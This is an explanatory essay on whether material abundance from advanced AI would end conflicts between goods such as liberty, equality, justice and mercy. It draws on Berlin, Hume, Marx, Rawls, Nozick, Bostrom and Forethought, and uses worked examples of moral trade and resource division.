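# Whether material abundance from advanced AI would end conflicts between different goods

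## The question and the distinctions it needs

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic goods, such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy, that can conflict and cannot be reduced to a single good. Pluralists have long used this view to argue against rulers and ideologies that promise a perfect society. If the goods conflict, a society arranged entirely around one of them must give up some of the others. By the same argument, an AI that set values for everyone would have to sacrifice real goods to secure the ones it favoured, however wise it was.

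Some people think that even a global dictator, as the single setter of values, could have a good chance of producing a nearly ideal future, because the dictator would work out what is valuable and then pursue it. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues against this view, but a surprising number of people who read its drafts held it.

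One reply to the pluralists is that people do value many different things, but most conflicts between those things come from shortage. A town that can afford either a library or a clinic, but not both, has to choose, while a richer town can build both. On this view, if AI and robots made nearly everything cheap, nobody would need to sacrifice one good for another. Whether that is right depends on how many conflicts between goods come from shortage, and several terms in the dispute need to be defined before anyone can count them.

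### What pluralists hold

The best-known modern pluralist is Isaiah Berlin (1909–97), a philosopher and historian of ideas at Oxford. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Isaiah Berlin* lists the clashes he had in mind: liberty with equality or public order, mercy with justice, love with impartiality, knowledge with happiness, and spontaneity with dependability. Berlin thought these clashes come from the nature of the goods, so a world without the clashes would also lack the goods as people know them.

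The difference between pluralism and relativism matters to the complaint about AI. In an address published in The New York Review of Books in March 1988, Berlin described the relativist's attitude as "I prefer coffee, you prefer champagne", with no more to be said. A pluralist thinks that people with other values are usually pursuing something good, which she can understand and might even have pursued herself. A ruler who ignored liberty or equality would disappoint some people even if these were only tastes, but on the pluralist's view he would also lose something of value.

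Monism is the rival of pluralism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) defines monists as those who claim that there is only one ultimate value, for example pleasure, and that friendship or knowledge matters only so far as it contributes to that value. Shortage forces losses even where only one value is at stake. The same entry reports an example from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, in which someone can give either five units of pleasure to one person or ten units to another. The monist chooses the ten, and the first person goes without. With fifteen units to hand out, both people could have their share. A pluralist can agree that wealth would prevent losses of this sort, but she denies that all losses are like this.

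### Incompatible goods and incommensurable goods

Berlin used "incommensurable" loosely, and the term has since taken on several meanings. Chang (2013) distinguishes them in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, and two matter here.

Two goods are incompatible when nobody can fully realize both in the same case, life or society. One of Berlin's pairs, as Chang describes it, is knowledge and happiness: a woman who learns that her husband has been unfaithful gains the truth but may lose her peace of mind. Tutor de Ureta (2019), in *Incompatibility, Incommensurability, and Rationality in Value Pluralism*, reads Berlin as meaning that two ends cannot combine at their maximum, though people can often find a compromise with less of each. Actual societies can therefore have some liberty and some equality without refuting pluralism, which holds that they have less of each than they could have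 had by pursuing it alone.

Two goods are incommensurable when they cannot be measured on a common scale. Chang's example is pleasure and fairness. A yardstick measures the difference between two lengths in inches, but nothing measures the difference between the fairness of progressive taxation and the pleasure of eating blueberry pie, and it makes no sense to call the first three times as valuable as the second. The two can still be compared, since someone can be sure that a fair tax system matters more than a slice of pie without being able to say how much more.

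(Some philosophers mean something stronger. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, two things are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagined a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. Yet they cannot be exactly equal, since a slightly improved legal career would then beat the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. Chang's weaker sense, the lack of a common scale, is the one that applies from here on.)

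Whether two goods are compatible is a separate question from whether they have a common measure. If two rescue teams need the same helicopter, their goods are incompatible that day, even if both teams measure success in lives saved. Pie and fair taxation have no common measure, but a country can have both at the same time.

Wealth first affects whether goods are incompatible. It cannot create a scale for comparing goods where none exists, but it can let people have both goods, so that they don't need to rank them. Chang describes someone offered a thrilling job in a city far from her friends. If exciting work is no substitute for friendship, she loses something whichever way she decides. But if travel cost almost nothing, or if her friends no longer needed their own jobs and could move with her, she could take the job and keep her friends without having to decide how much friendship a good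 job is worth.

Incommensurability matters again, though, wherever people must still choose between goods. Losing one good is then a real loss that a gain in the other may not make up, and an AI that had to decide for everyone would have no common measure for weighing them. The defense of abundance therefore works only if abundance removes nearly all of the serious incompatibilities. If it removes only the small ones, the pluralist's objection to a single setter of values still applies to the rest.

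### How abundant is abundant?

In this dispute, abundance means that AI and robots make material goods and skilled work so cheap that people can meet almost any ordinary demand, though resources stay finite. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, sketches how an economy might get there, assuming AI that matches people at every intellectual task and robots that soon match them at physical ones. Machines can then do the work of making more machines, so the supply of human labour no longer limits growth.

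In one scenario that Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled, full automation arrives within 20 years and output then grows by 18 percent a year. By Korinek's figures, output in advanced countries has grown about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution, and an economy growing at 18 percent a year would repeat that rise in roughly eighteen years. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, because the result depends on assumptions about the difficulty of human work. In another scenario, some tasks always remain for people and growth stays at about 2 percent.

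Korinek doesn't expect "post-scarcity", a popular idea in Silicon Valley of a future in which all the goods people need are plentiful and free. Economists call a good scarce whenever its price is above zero, so a good can be both plentiful and scarce, and he thinks scarcity in this sense will always remain. Even a low price is a sign that using the good for one purpose leaves less for another. His example is a hundred million dollars, which could pay for training a new AI system or for feeding hungry people in Africa, but not both. People still face such choices, though they are far richer than their ancestors were.

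Abundance is a matter of degree, and very cheap goods differ from unlimited ones. If bread cost a thousandth of what it costs now, no household would think about the price, but a large enough order would still empty the bakeries. Ideas and digital files are closer to unlimited, because one person's use of them leaves just as much for everyone else, though patents and copyright deliberately make them scarce. Land is at the other extreme. Korinek expects it to gain value as machines multiply, since nobody can manufacture more of the earth's surface. He also names energy and raw materials as limits, though ones that technology may push back. An original painting such as the *Mona Lisa* is also fixed in supply, however good the copies are.

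Prices are also relative, so if robots become cheaper compared with houses, houses become more expensive compared with robots. Korinek thinks the relative prices of housing, energy and food may rise. Two people who both want bread are therefore in a much better position in a rich future than two people who both want the same hilltop.

### Two claims and a test

The defence of abundance contains two claims, and either could be true without the other.

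The scarcity claim is that goods such as health and learning, or work and friendship, conflict because money and skilled labor are scarce, and that the conflict would end if there were enough of both.

The separate-places claim is that goods that cannot exist in the same place can each have their own. A strict religious community and a city of permanent carnival would ruin each other on the same streets, but with enough land and energy both can exist. This concedes a good deal to pluralists such as Berlin, who questioned the old hope that all values must be compatible somewhere in a 1958 lecture that also circulates as *Positive versus Negative Liberty*. The separate-places claim is compatible with his doubt because it only requires that people can pursue conflicting values in different places. It would also change the AI's task to dividing resources among communities and leaving each to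 its own values.

To judge either claim, one has to know which conflicts are about resources. In *Moral Pluralism and Conflict*, Ferrell distinguishes two pictures of conflict, one as a competition for resources and the other as a contest of values. Berlin made a similar distinction in his 1988 address. He said that where everyone accepts the same goals, the only remaining problems concern means, and technology can solve them all.

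This leaves out a case that defenders of abundance rely on heavily, in which people with different goals clash only over resources. Suppose one group wants a valley for a monastery and another wants it for a racetrack. They disagree about how to live, but a second valley of the same kind would end the quarrel without changing anybody's mind. So a difference in values is not enough to show that a conflict would outlast scarcity.

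Conflicts between goods are better divided into resource conflicts and conceptual conflicts. The test is whether the conflict would remain if each side had all the resources it asked for. A resource conflict would disappear, while a conceptual conflict would remain because it follows from what the goods are. Resources here include money, materials, land, energy and labour. They do not include victory in the conflict, because if a side could ask for that, the test would not distinguish the two kinds.

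Some disagreements come from differing beliefs about the facts and belong to neither kind of conflict. Forethought points out that two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences from it. Better evidence would settle that disagreement, and an AI might well provide that evidence, but doing so is different from making people rich.

What people ask for can also change as they get richer. People with very different outlooks agree today that health and wealth are valuable, and Forethought's explanation is that both help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who wants the greatest possible pleasure and someone who wants to satisfy her preferences may build very different lives. The test therefore has to cover what the sides would ask for when rich, which may be harder to reconcile than what they ask for now.

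A conflict between incommensurable goods can still be a resource conflict, which enough resources would end. Suppose a hospital has one ward that treats heart attacks and another that cares for the dying. Each needs thirty nurses, but the budget pays for only forty, so at least one ward must go short. Saving a life and easing a death are different goods, and the managers have to weigh them without a common unit. If the budget paid for sixty nurses, they would no longer have to weigh them.

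The test, however, assumes more resources than any real economy could provide. Sixty nurses is an ordinary demand, but if the heart ward asked for every extra hour of life that any treatment could buy, at any expense, even a very rich hospital might run out. This would still count as a resource conflict, because the label means that wealth is the right kind of remedy, whether or not there will ever be enough of it. But if a conflict remains when both sides have everything they asked for, no smaller amount will end it.

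The second easy case is a judge who must punish or pardon a prisoner guilty of a serious crime. Justice calls for the sentence and mercy for the pardon. Abundance could provide all the prisons and guards requested by those who want him punished, and all the houses, teachers and money that those who want him pardoned could use for his fresh start. The judge would still face the same choice, because the two sides disagree about what should happen to one man, and no amount of resources lets him both serve his full sentence and go free. She can halve the sentence, which is a compromise of the sort Tutor de Ureta describes, with each good below its maximum. Separate places don't help either, because even if a court in another country pardons everyone who comes before it, this prisoner will still have served his sentence or not.

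## The case that scarcity is the source of conflict

The claim that scarcity is the source of conflict is much older than AI. In *Of Justice* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined that nature had given people such "profuse abundance" that everybody had whatever they could want, without work or worry about the future. The weather is always mild, so nobody needs clothes, good food grows wild, and people spend their days on music, poetry and conversation. Hume believed that kindness and the other social virtues would flourish in such a world, but that nobody would ever have thought of justice. If somebody took the fruit that a man was about to eat, he could reach for another just as good, so he would gain nothing by calling the first one his.

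As real-world evidence, Hume also noted that nobody divides air or water into private shares where they are unlimited, even though people cannot live without them. People treat land the same way where it is fertile and plentiful and inhabitants are few. At the opposite extreme, after a shipwreck or in a starving city, he thought people would rightly seize what they needed to survive, because property rules would no longer do any good. Ordinary life lies between these extremes, with enough to make fair shares worth arranging but too little for everyone to have everything.

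In *Justice and Property*, reprinted from his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that either "perfect abundance" or "extensive generosity" would make justice useless. If people cared about strangers as much as about themselves, they would need no fences, even with no more food than there is now. Quarrels over property therefore require both scarcity and people who put themselves first.

Generosity does less to resolve conflicts between goods. Even if the hospital managers with too few nurses for two wards were entirely selfless, they would still have to decide which ward went short, whereas more nurses could spare them that choice.

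Hume's conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because he used "justice" mainly to mean the rules about who owns what. He gives a good reason to think that people with unlimited supplies would not need property. But they might still need rules about assault, or about who may marry whom, since these rules don't divide up a supply of anything.

Karl Marx treated abundance as a stage of history rather than a thought experiment. His *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, written in 1875 about the draft programme of a German workers' party, describes two phases of communist society. In the first, workers receive goods in proportion to their work, after deductions for common needs such as schools. The rule is equal in that it measures everyone by labour, but it leaves workers unequally well off because some are stronger than others and some have more children to feed. Marx called this rule "bourgeois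 right", and he thought that any system of rights would have the same defect, because it applies one measure to people who differ.

Marx thought society could leave bourgeois right behind only in the later phase of communism, when wealth flows more abundantly. It could then adopt the rule "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs". He also expected that by then the division of labour would no longer tie people to one narrow occupation and that they would want to work for its own sake, so he was relying on a change in people as well as on wealth. But he didn't think such a change would be enough without wealth. In *The German Ideology*, written with Friedrich Engels in the 1840s, he warned that a revolution among poor people would only spread poverty, and the struggle over necessities would start again.

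### The version with AI

Neither Hume nor Marx explained in detail where unlimited goods would come from. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), thinks AI could supply something close to them. Big Think's *Philosopher Nick Bostrom’s predictions on life in an AI utopia*, an interview about his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, presents him as arguing that the future will remove the need for conflict over scarce resources. That is the interviewer's wording, and Bostrom's quoted remarks are milder. He expects "an enormously big pie" and says that people find it easier to be generous after a windfall, while in a shortage "it's just a question of who is going to starve". This links Hume's two conditions, since wealth makes generosity easier and generous people can settle their differences with less than unlimited wealth.

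A more careful version appears in an earlier paper he wrote with two Oxford colleagues, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020). They assumed for the sake of analysis that cheap machines would one day replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. They then asked how this should change people's views about dividing wealth and power, whatever those views are.

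Their answer depends on values with diminishing returns, for which the first resources do most of the good. Such a value is satiable if a limited quantity of resources satisfies it almost fully. For example, once everyone has enough to eat, more food does nothing further to satisfy the desire that nobody should go hungry. Satisfying a value like this may take most of a small economy's resources, but it takes only a tiny fraction of a very large economy's, leaving nearly everything for other purposes.

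Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the world economy would have to be 50 to 75 times larger than it was in 2017 to give every person on earth a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year, along with futuristic healthcare and entertainment, for 5 percent of world output. That growth would take about six doublings. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. At the 18 percent annual growth in Korinek and Suh's full-automation scenario, they would take about 25 years. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Bostrom and colleagues cite, thinks the economy might double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence arrives.

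Once an economy is that large, whether its rulers are generous at all matters more than how generous they are. If 0.1 percent of a state's output were enough to give everybody in the world an excellent life, it would matter enormously whether the state gave 0.1 percent or nothing, and far less whether it gave 0.1 percent or 10 percent. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

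These examples concern poverty, but another concerns a conflict between two values. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about giving consumers the meat they want and a little about animal welfare. While the country is poor, she allows factory farming because it keeps meat cheap. As people get richer, cheap meat matters less to them, and eventually she discourages factory farming by law, though her values have not changed. A planner who cared more about animals would act sooner, but both would pass the same law once people were rich enough. Only a planner who cared nothing for animals would never pass it. Bostrom and colleagues add that technology might end the conflict by producing meat substitutes that satisfy meat eaters without harming animals.

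Pluralists object to letting a single actor set the values. A serious reply is that an AI with lopsided values might satisfy nearly all the others too, so long as it gave each of them some small weight. Bostrom and colleagues say that this "epsilon-magnanimity" could arise if many actors with different values each kept some influence, or if one extremely powerful actor were slightly generous. They describe the result as a weak form of "practical value pluralism". It is weak because the ruler may believe that there is only one basic good, provided she devotes a few resources to what other people think is good.

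But Bostrom and colleagues limit their claim to satiable values that at least a few people hold and that nobody opposes except because of the cost. Suppose a small sect wants to build a temple and to be allowed to keep its daughters out of school. In a rich world the temple would cost other people almost nothing, so growth can satisfy the first wish. Keeping the girls at home costs other people almost nothing even today, and they oppose it anyway, so the conditions exclude the second. Bostrom and colleagues make a good case that wealth can end resource conflicts at little cost, but they do not claim that all conflicts are about resources.

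### Why rivals might prefer to share

Abundance could still leave people fighting over who controls it, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that larger potential gains give rivals more reason to cooperate. The paper argues that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. That technology alone might eventually more than double average incomes, and AI and robot labour could raise them much further, until each person could have thousands of AI and robot assistants.

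If leaders saw this coming, the paper argues, they might care more about managing the transition well and less about getting a slightly bigger share. As a rough calculation, suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output, and a well-managed transition makes the world a hundred times richer. If the country agreed to take only a tenth of the new total, it would still be forty times richer than before. Fighting for the whole might leave it with nothing, or destroy much of the wealth at stake.

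The paper also argues that countries should make such an agreement early, before anyone knows who will win, because a rival who has already won has no reason to share. While the outcome is uncertain, both rivals would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything. Bostrom and colleagues similarly argue that most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than take a one-in-ten chance of power over ten lives.

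Whether it makes sense to prefer the guaranteed share depends on what the resources are for. It does for satiable values, since 20 percent of an enormous total is enough to satisfy them. For a linear value, where each further unit counts as much as the last, a certain 20 percent is worth the same as a 20 percent chance of everything. A government that wants above all to be stronger than its rival gains nothing when both become forty times richer.

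*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does not treat shared abundance as the default. A few people might capture most of the new wealth, or governments might limit it to protect interests that AI-driven growth would hurt. Even if there were enough for everyone, those who held the wealth would still have to share it.

### The whole argument on a podcast

The full argument from AI to the end of value conflict also appears in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study of what people say about AI risk. The study used several language models to extract chains of reasoning from nearly 500 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview show, and then grouped the chains that rely on the same mechanism. One group, labelled "Superintelligence creates abundance and dissolves value conflict", contains a single chain from one speaker, whom the catalogue does not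 name.

The argument is that superintelligence would greatly speed up technological and material progress, creating a radical abundance of resources. Scarcity creates trade-offs between value systems, in which one side gains only what another loses. Abundance would relax or remove those trade-offs, so people could satisfy several value systems at the same time.

The last step does not follow from the others. Even if abundance removed the trade-offs between value systems that scarcity causes, any trade-offs with another source would remain. Someone could accept everything about superintelligence and growth and still deny that the supporters of every value system could all have what they want. The speaker needs the further premise that scarcity causes nearly all the trade-offs, which pluralists such as Berlin deny.

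The speaker can't fairly be blamed for the gap, because language models worded the steps. Two human reviewers compared 200 of the extracted chains with summaries of the conversations and accepted 196 without reservation. The catalogue also doesn't show how widely people hold the view. Koçak and colleagues found 87 optimistic conclusions about extinction risk on the show, and this argument supports only one of them. But the guests seldom argued about values. When optimists and pessimists about extinction disagreed, the root was usually a forecast or a claim about causes, and only about 11 percent of the roots were differences over values.

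### One condition among several

Several philosophers accept much of what Hume and Marx wrote about scarcity but deny that it is the only source of conflict. John Rawls adopted Hume's account in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), using the phrase "the circumstances of justice" for the conditions in which people need principles for dividing the benefits of cooperation. One of these conditions is moderate scarcity. Another is that people have different plans of life and conceptions of the good, and hold different religious, philosophical and political beliefs.

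In Rawls's account, these different plans lead people to make conflicting claims on resources. A defender of abundance can therefore argue that the differences matter because resources are scarce, as when the monastery and the racetrack needed the same valley. This is a good reply within limits, and it probably applies to much of ordinary politics, where people with different priorities compete for the same budget.

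The scarcity argument does not cover disagreements over something that people cannot duplicate. Suppose a mother believes her baby must be baptised now, and the father believes that people should be baptised only once they can choose it for themselves. The parents have all the churches, priests and money they need. More wealth would not settle their disagreement, because the child will either have been baptised as a baby or not. Defenders of abundance may add that people who disagree can live in separate places, but that is a different argument, and it does little to help two people raising the same child.

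Rawls later gave such differences more weight. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he treats deep disagreement about religion and morality as the normal result of people using their reason under free institutions. If he is right, we should expect more such disagreement in a rich and free society.

Steven Lukes, a British political theorist, made a similar objection to Marx in *Marxism and Morality* (1985). He lists scarcity, selfishness, conflicting conceptions of the good, and limited knowledge and understanding as conditions that make rules of right necessary. Marx hoped to leave bourgeois right behind, which would require all four to disappear, but abundance directly removes only scarcity.

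The AI version of the argument has a better answer to Lukes on one point than Marx had. Machines that make goods cheap could also make knowledge easier to get, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI advisers might help people reason about ethics as well as policy. Some quarrels would end if everybody understood the consequences. But that benefit would come from better information rather than abundance, so a poor society with the same advisers could have it too. It also leaves open what happens when two well-informed people want different things for the same child.

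Marx's followers can also reply that scarcity, and the class divisions that come with it, produce the conflicting conceptions of the good in the first place. Marx wrote in the *Critique* that right can never be higher than the economic structure of society. There is surely some truth in this. A morality that praises thrift and condemns wasted food makes most sense to people who have been hungry, and it may matter less to their well-fed grandchildren. But the scarcity claim holds only if nearly every deep difference in values would fade in the same way. On Forethought's account of why people agree about health and wealth, their differences may instead become more visible once they have plenty of both.

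G. A. Cohen, a Canadian philosopher who spent much of his career on Marx, argued in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995) that Marx relied on abundance because he was too pessimistic about people. Marx thought that society would go on fighting as long as people's interests seriously conflicted. He thought only almost limitless wealth could prevent this, so he had to believe that such wealth was coming. Cohen doubted that the planet could supply it, and he thought that people might not need it. At some lower level of wealth, their interests would still conflict, but they could settle the conflicts without force if enough of them were willing to give something up for the sake of equality.

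Bostrom and colleagues are closer to Cohen than to Marx here, since they also combine finite wealth with some willingness to give. This suggests that the argument is strongest when its defenders promise less abundance than Hume's imaginary world has. Wealth doesn't have to remove every conflict if it makes concessions so easy that people hardly mind making them. In the meat example, consumers do lose something when factory farming becomes harder, but by then they are rich enough that the higher price barely affects them.

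Cheap concessions have the same limit as plentiful goods. Wealth makes a concession easier only if people give up money or something money can replace. The father who gives way over the baptism gives up neither, so giving way would be no easier for him if he were rich.

These arguments show that scarcity is sufficient for conflict. Where two goods need the same limited supply, people must give up some of one to have more of the other, however reasonable they are. The usual evidence also supports this, including wars over water and land and the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, in which two groups of boys at a camp came to blows after researchers made them compete for food. But the scarcity claim requires scarcity to be necessary for conflict, or nearly so, since otherwise conflicts could continue after scarcity had ended. Ice is sufficient to make a car skid, but clearing all the ice would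 not prevent skids on wet roads or loose gravel. Hume argued that scarcity is necessary, but only for disputes about property. Extending his conclusion to conflicts between liberty and equality, or between mercy and justice, takes a separate argument for each, which examples of people fighting over scarce resources cannot provide.

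## The case that every good can be realized somewhere

Someone who thinks abundance would end conflicts between goods can admit that scarcity is only one source of them and still argue that incompatible goods can be realized in separate places. If a silent monastery and an all-night carnival cannot share a street, wealth can make it possible to put them in different places, so that neither has to give anything up for the other.

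### Communities that people can leave

The American political philosopher Robert Nozick gave this idea its best-known form in the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Most of the book defends a minimal state, which does little more than protect people from force and theft and enforce contracts. In the last chapter he asks whether such a state could inspire anyone, and he starts by granting the pluralist's main point. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023), a guide to the chapter, quotes his remark that it is "impossible simultaneously and continually to realize all social and political goods". Nozick also thinks that nobody else would choose exactly the world he would most like to live in, so he asks in what sense a single world could be the best for everyone.

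Nozick's answer starts with a thought experiment in which anyone could create a world by imagining it and fill it with whatever people he liked, but those people had the same power and could leave for worlds of their own. Most worlds would soon empty. If a man imagined a kingdom in which he exploited everyone else, his subjects would leave for the same kingdom without him. A world would last only if no group of its members would be better off leaving together. Nozick thought that worlds would compete for members as firms compete for workers. Each person would then receive about what his presence was worth to the others, unless everyone in a world had agreed on another rule, such as equal shares.

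In Nozick's thought experiment, a man imagining a world to rule could fill it with subjects who wanted nothing more than to serve him and so would never leave. Nozick ruled this out, but Forethought expects that people will be able to design digital minds that serve willingly and never complain. If a community consisted of such minds, the fact that nobody left would not show that it treated its members well.

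Since nobody can create worlds by thinking of them, Nozick's practical proposal is a society of many communities, which he called a framework for utopia. People may found any community they like, join one that will have them, and leave when they wish. A community can restrict its members' freedom, for example by holding all property in common, forbidding certain books or refusing to let members keep their own income, because they chose to live there. A central authority stops communities from invading one another, settles their disputes and protects each person's right to leave.

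This argument accepts the pluralist's claim that goods can conflict, but holds that different communities can choose different balances between them. If liberty and equality conflict, a commune can choose more equality and a trading port more liberty, and people can join whichever comes closer to the balance they prefer. Nozick doubted that everyone would agree on a single balance, because people differ so much. He asked his readers to describe one society that would be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Frank Sinatra and the Buddha, among many others.

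In 1974, Robert Nozick thought that having many communities would be better even if one kind of society were best for everybody, because nobody could work out in advance what that society was like. People would have to try living in different communities, abandon the bad ones and copy the good ones. He added that simulating them on a computer would not be enough. A very capable AI might predict much better how a community would turn out, which would weaken this argument, but it would not make people want the same kind of life.

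Nozick listed several ways in which the real world falls short of the thought experiment, and abundance would help with some of them. Moving costs money, and so does finding out what life elsewhere is like. Cheap transport and AI advisers would reduce both costs. A community also needs enough members to keep it going. Thirty people who want to live by an unusual rule cannot staff a hospital today, but they could have one if robots did most of the work. Robots would not help someone who wants to sing in a choir of two hundred people and finds only forty who will move there with her. (Nozick's imaginary worlds never have this problem, since their founders can think up more singers.)

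Leaving a community is harder than joining one, however rich people are. Nozick saw that someone who has spent much of her life in a community, and whose friends all live there, cannot easily leave when it changes its rules. He suggested that members could sign contracts entitling them to compensation for such changes. Children would not have signed these contracts, and he had no settled answer for them. Someone would have to make sure children knew about other ways of life, even though their parents might have founded the community partly to keep that knowledge out.

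### One galaxy for the majority

Communities on one planet still share its air, seas and borders, but Forethought gives an example in which groups divide up galaxies. Suppose that most people in a future society hold fairly ordinary moral views, which a pleasant and recognisably human future would almost completely satisfy. A smaller group believes in total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the greatest total wellbeing, so it wants to fill as much of the universe as it can with happy lives. The majority could take the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could take all the other reachable galaxies. Each group would then have a future close to the best possible one by its own standards.

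The majority gives up nearly all the stars in this bargain, but it had little use for other galaxies, and the utilitarians give up only one galaxy out of a great many. Forethought thinks trade could lead to such a division even if one group were much smaller than the other.

The bargain is a moral trade, an exchange that makes the world better by each party's own moral standards. Forethought cites a 2015 article on the subject by the philosopher Toby Ord and gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. If Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering, both think the world has improved, though neither has changed the other's mind.

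Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) considers a harder case, in which two groups want nearly opposite things. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, with all the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if that means eliminating most wild habitats. The groups are racing to control the first AI that could impose one side's values on the future, and each has an even chance of winning. If winning is worth 100 to each side and losing is worth 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

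But suppose the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. The welfarists could then remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists would miss least, and keep a few of every kind. If the ecologists thought this about 60 percent as good as winning, both sides would get 60 for certain. Both gain because they don't care equally about the same animals, even though neither comes to share the other's aims. Tomasik made up the figures to show how such a gain could arise.

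Better technology would remove some motives for trade. Investors often trade because they disagree about what will happen, and superintelligent advisers might reduce that disagreement. Forethought lists other motives that would remain. One group might want habitable planets, while another wants to preserve beautiful regions of space. Some people might especially value our own solar system, while others might not mind where their resources are. Some might want things soon and others might be happy to wait. Groups may also feel differently about a risk nobody can remove, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

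Advanced AI might also make deals easier to strike. Forethought suggests that AI delegates could search for bargains for far longer than people can, and that superintelligence could make unbreakable contracts. Distance would make deals harder, though. Tomasik calculates that radio signals from the edges of the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes ours, would take 55 million years to reach a congress at its centre, and the congress's decisions would take as long to travel back. He thinks factions could most easily divide the universe before the first spacecraft leave.

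Some people would refuse a deal. Tomasik notes that offering people money for something they hold sacred tends to make them less willing to give it up, though they will sometimes exchange it for something else they hold sacred. A good also gets its own place only if someone with resources or influence cares about it. Tomasik accepts that each side's share depends on its power, since a group that would certainly lose a fight has little to bargain with. Forethought worries for a similar reason about a future in which only a few people hold power, because many values might then have nobody to bargain for them.

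### When two goods can share

Some values can be realized together in the same place. Forethought calls two views resource-compatible when the same resources could almost fully satisfy both, even if the best use of them on one view is mostly worthless on the other. For example, suppose some people value only bliss and others value mainly wisdom. Neither group would see much value in a society that had only what the other cared about, but both might value one whose members were very blissful and very wise.

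Forethought calls a use of resources that several groups value a hybrid good. Suppose two groups each rate a shared society at 90 percent of their ideal, and each would be twice as satisfied with all the resources as with half of them. Dividing the resources equally would give each group 50 percent of its ideal, so sharing is much better for both.

Berlin would have doubted this example, because he thought knowledge and happiness can conflict. Forethought claims only that the two groups might agree on such a society. They could agree only if the wisest possible people can also be as blissful as anyone could be, and that depends on the nature of wisdom and bliss rather than on resources.

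Similar values can be harder to combine than very different ones. Forethought gives the example of two people who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods. Nobody can worship both gods in a single act. Either worshipper would probably gain more from a deal with someone who cares mainly about the environment, since a temple in a protected forest might please both sides. The two worshippers could still each have a planet, which would end their conflict if one planet's worth of worship were enough for each.

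### How much each value would get

How well separate places can satisfy different values depends on how quickly each value reaches the point where more resources hardly matter. If a satiable value with x units of resources is x/(x + 1) satisfied, it is 50 percent satisfied with one unit, 90 percent with nine, and 99 percent with 99. A linear value, by contrast, always gets 1 percent of its maximum satisfaction from 1 percent of all the resources.

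| Total units | Division | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 and 1 | satiable, 50% | satiable, 50% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 and 1,000 | satiable, 99.9% | satiable, 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 and 5,000 | satiable, 99.98% | linear, 50% |
| 10,000 | 100 and 9,900 | satiable, 99.0% | linear, 99% |

If two satiable values split two units of resources equally, each is half satisfied, and either could be satisfied further at the other's expense. If they split 2,000 units equally, each is 99.9 percent satisfied. Receiving all 2,000 would add only about a twentieth of a percentage point, so almost no conflict remains between them.

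When one of the values is linear, the division of resources matters as well as their growth. An equal division of 10,000 units, or of any other total, leaves the linear value at 50 percent. If the satiable value gets 1 percent of the resources instead of half, it loses about one percentage point and the linear value gains 49. The utilitarians in Forethought's example need a bargain like this, because equal shares would deny them half of everything they want and hardly benefit the majority.

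Under this formula, the two values can never both reach 100 percent. If the satiable value gets s of N total units, the satiable value falls short by 1/(s + 1) and the linear value by s/N. These shortfalls are equal when s(s + 1) = N. With 10,100 units, the satiable value gets 100 and each value falls short by about 1 percent. Reducing both shortfalls to 0.1 percent takes 999,000 units, about a hundred times as many. At the 18 percent annual growth in Korinek and Suh's scenario, an economy would take about 28 years to grow that much.

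These percentages measure each value against its own ideal. When the two goods are incommensurable, the percentages don't show that a 1 percent loss in one matters as much as a 1 percent loss in the other.

Some values would not follow the formula. Tomasik imagines someone who believes the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. For her, half of the universe's matter would be worth a quarter as much as all of it. An even chance of getting everything would be worth half as much as the whole on average, so she would rather gamble than take half for certain. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

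### Near places and distant ones

*Stratified Utopia*, an online essay that builds on Forethought's example, gives another reason why people with different values could divide the universe. It distinguishes "mundane" values, such as enjoying parties, having the respect of friends and raising children, from "exotic" values, such as maximizing total wellbeing. A limited quantity of resources satisfies mundane values, which concern nearby people and places. Exotic values can be realized further as resources increase, and they give a distant galaxy or the far future the same weight as here and now. The author holds values of both kinds and thinks it a happy coincidence that they call for such different uses of the universe.

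Earth and its surroundings would go to the mundane values, and the regions farther out would go to increasingly exotic ones, in concentric layers. On Earth, people would still go to school and do ordinary jobs, but without extreme poverty or factory farming. Farther out, people might live for centuries, have mechanical bodies, or live inside computer simulations. In the outermost layers, matter might be used only to produce as much welfare as possible, perhaps in minds very unlike ours.

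The author describes this as a 99-to-1 split. Exotic values are 99 percent satisfied with 99 percent of the universe, and mundane values are also 99 percent satisfied with the remaining 1 percent. The mundane result matches the last row of the table, where the satiable value reached 99 percent with a hundredth of the resources.

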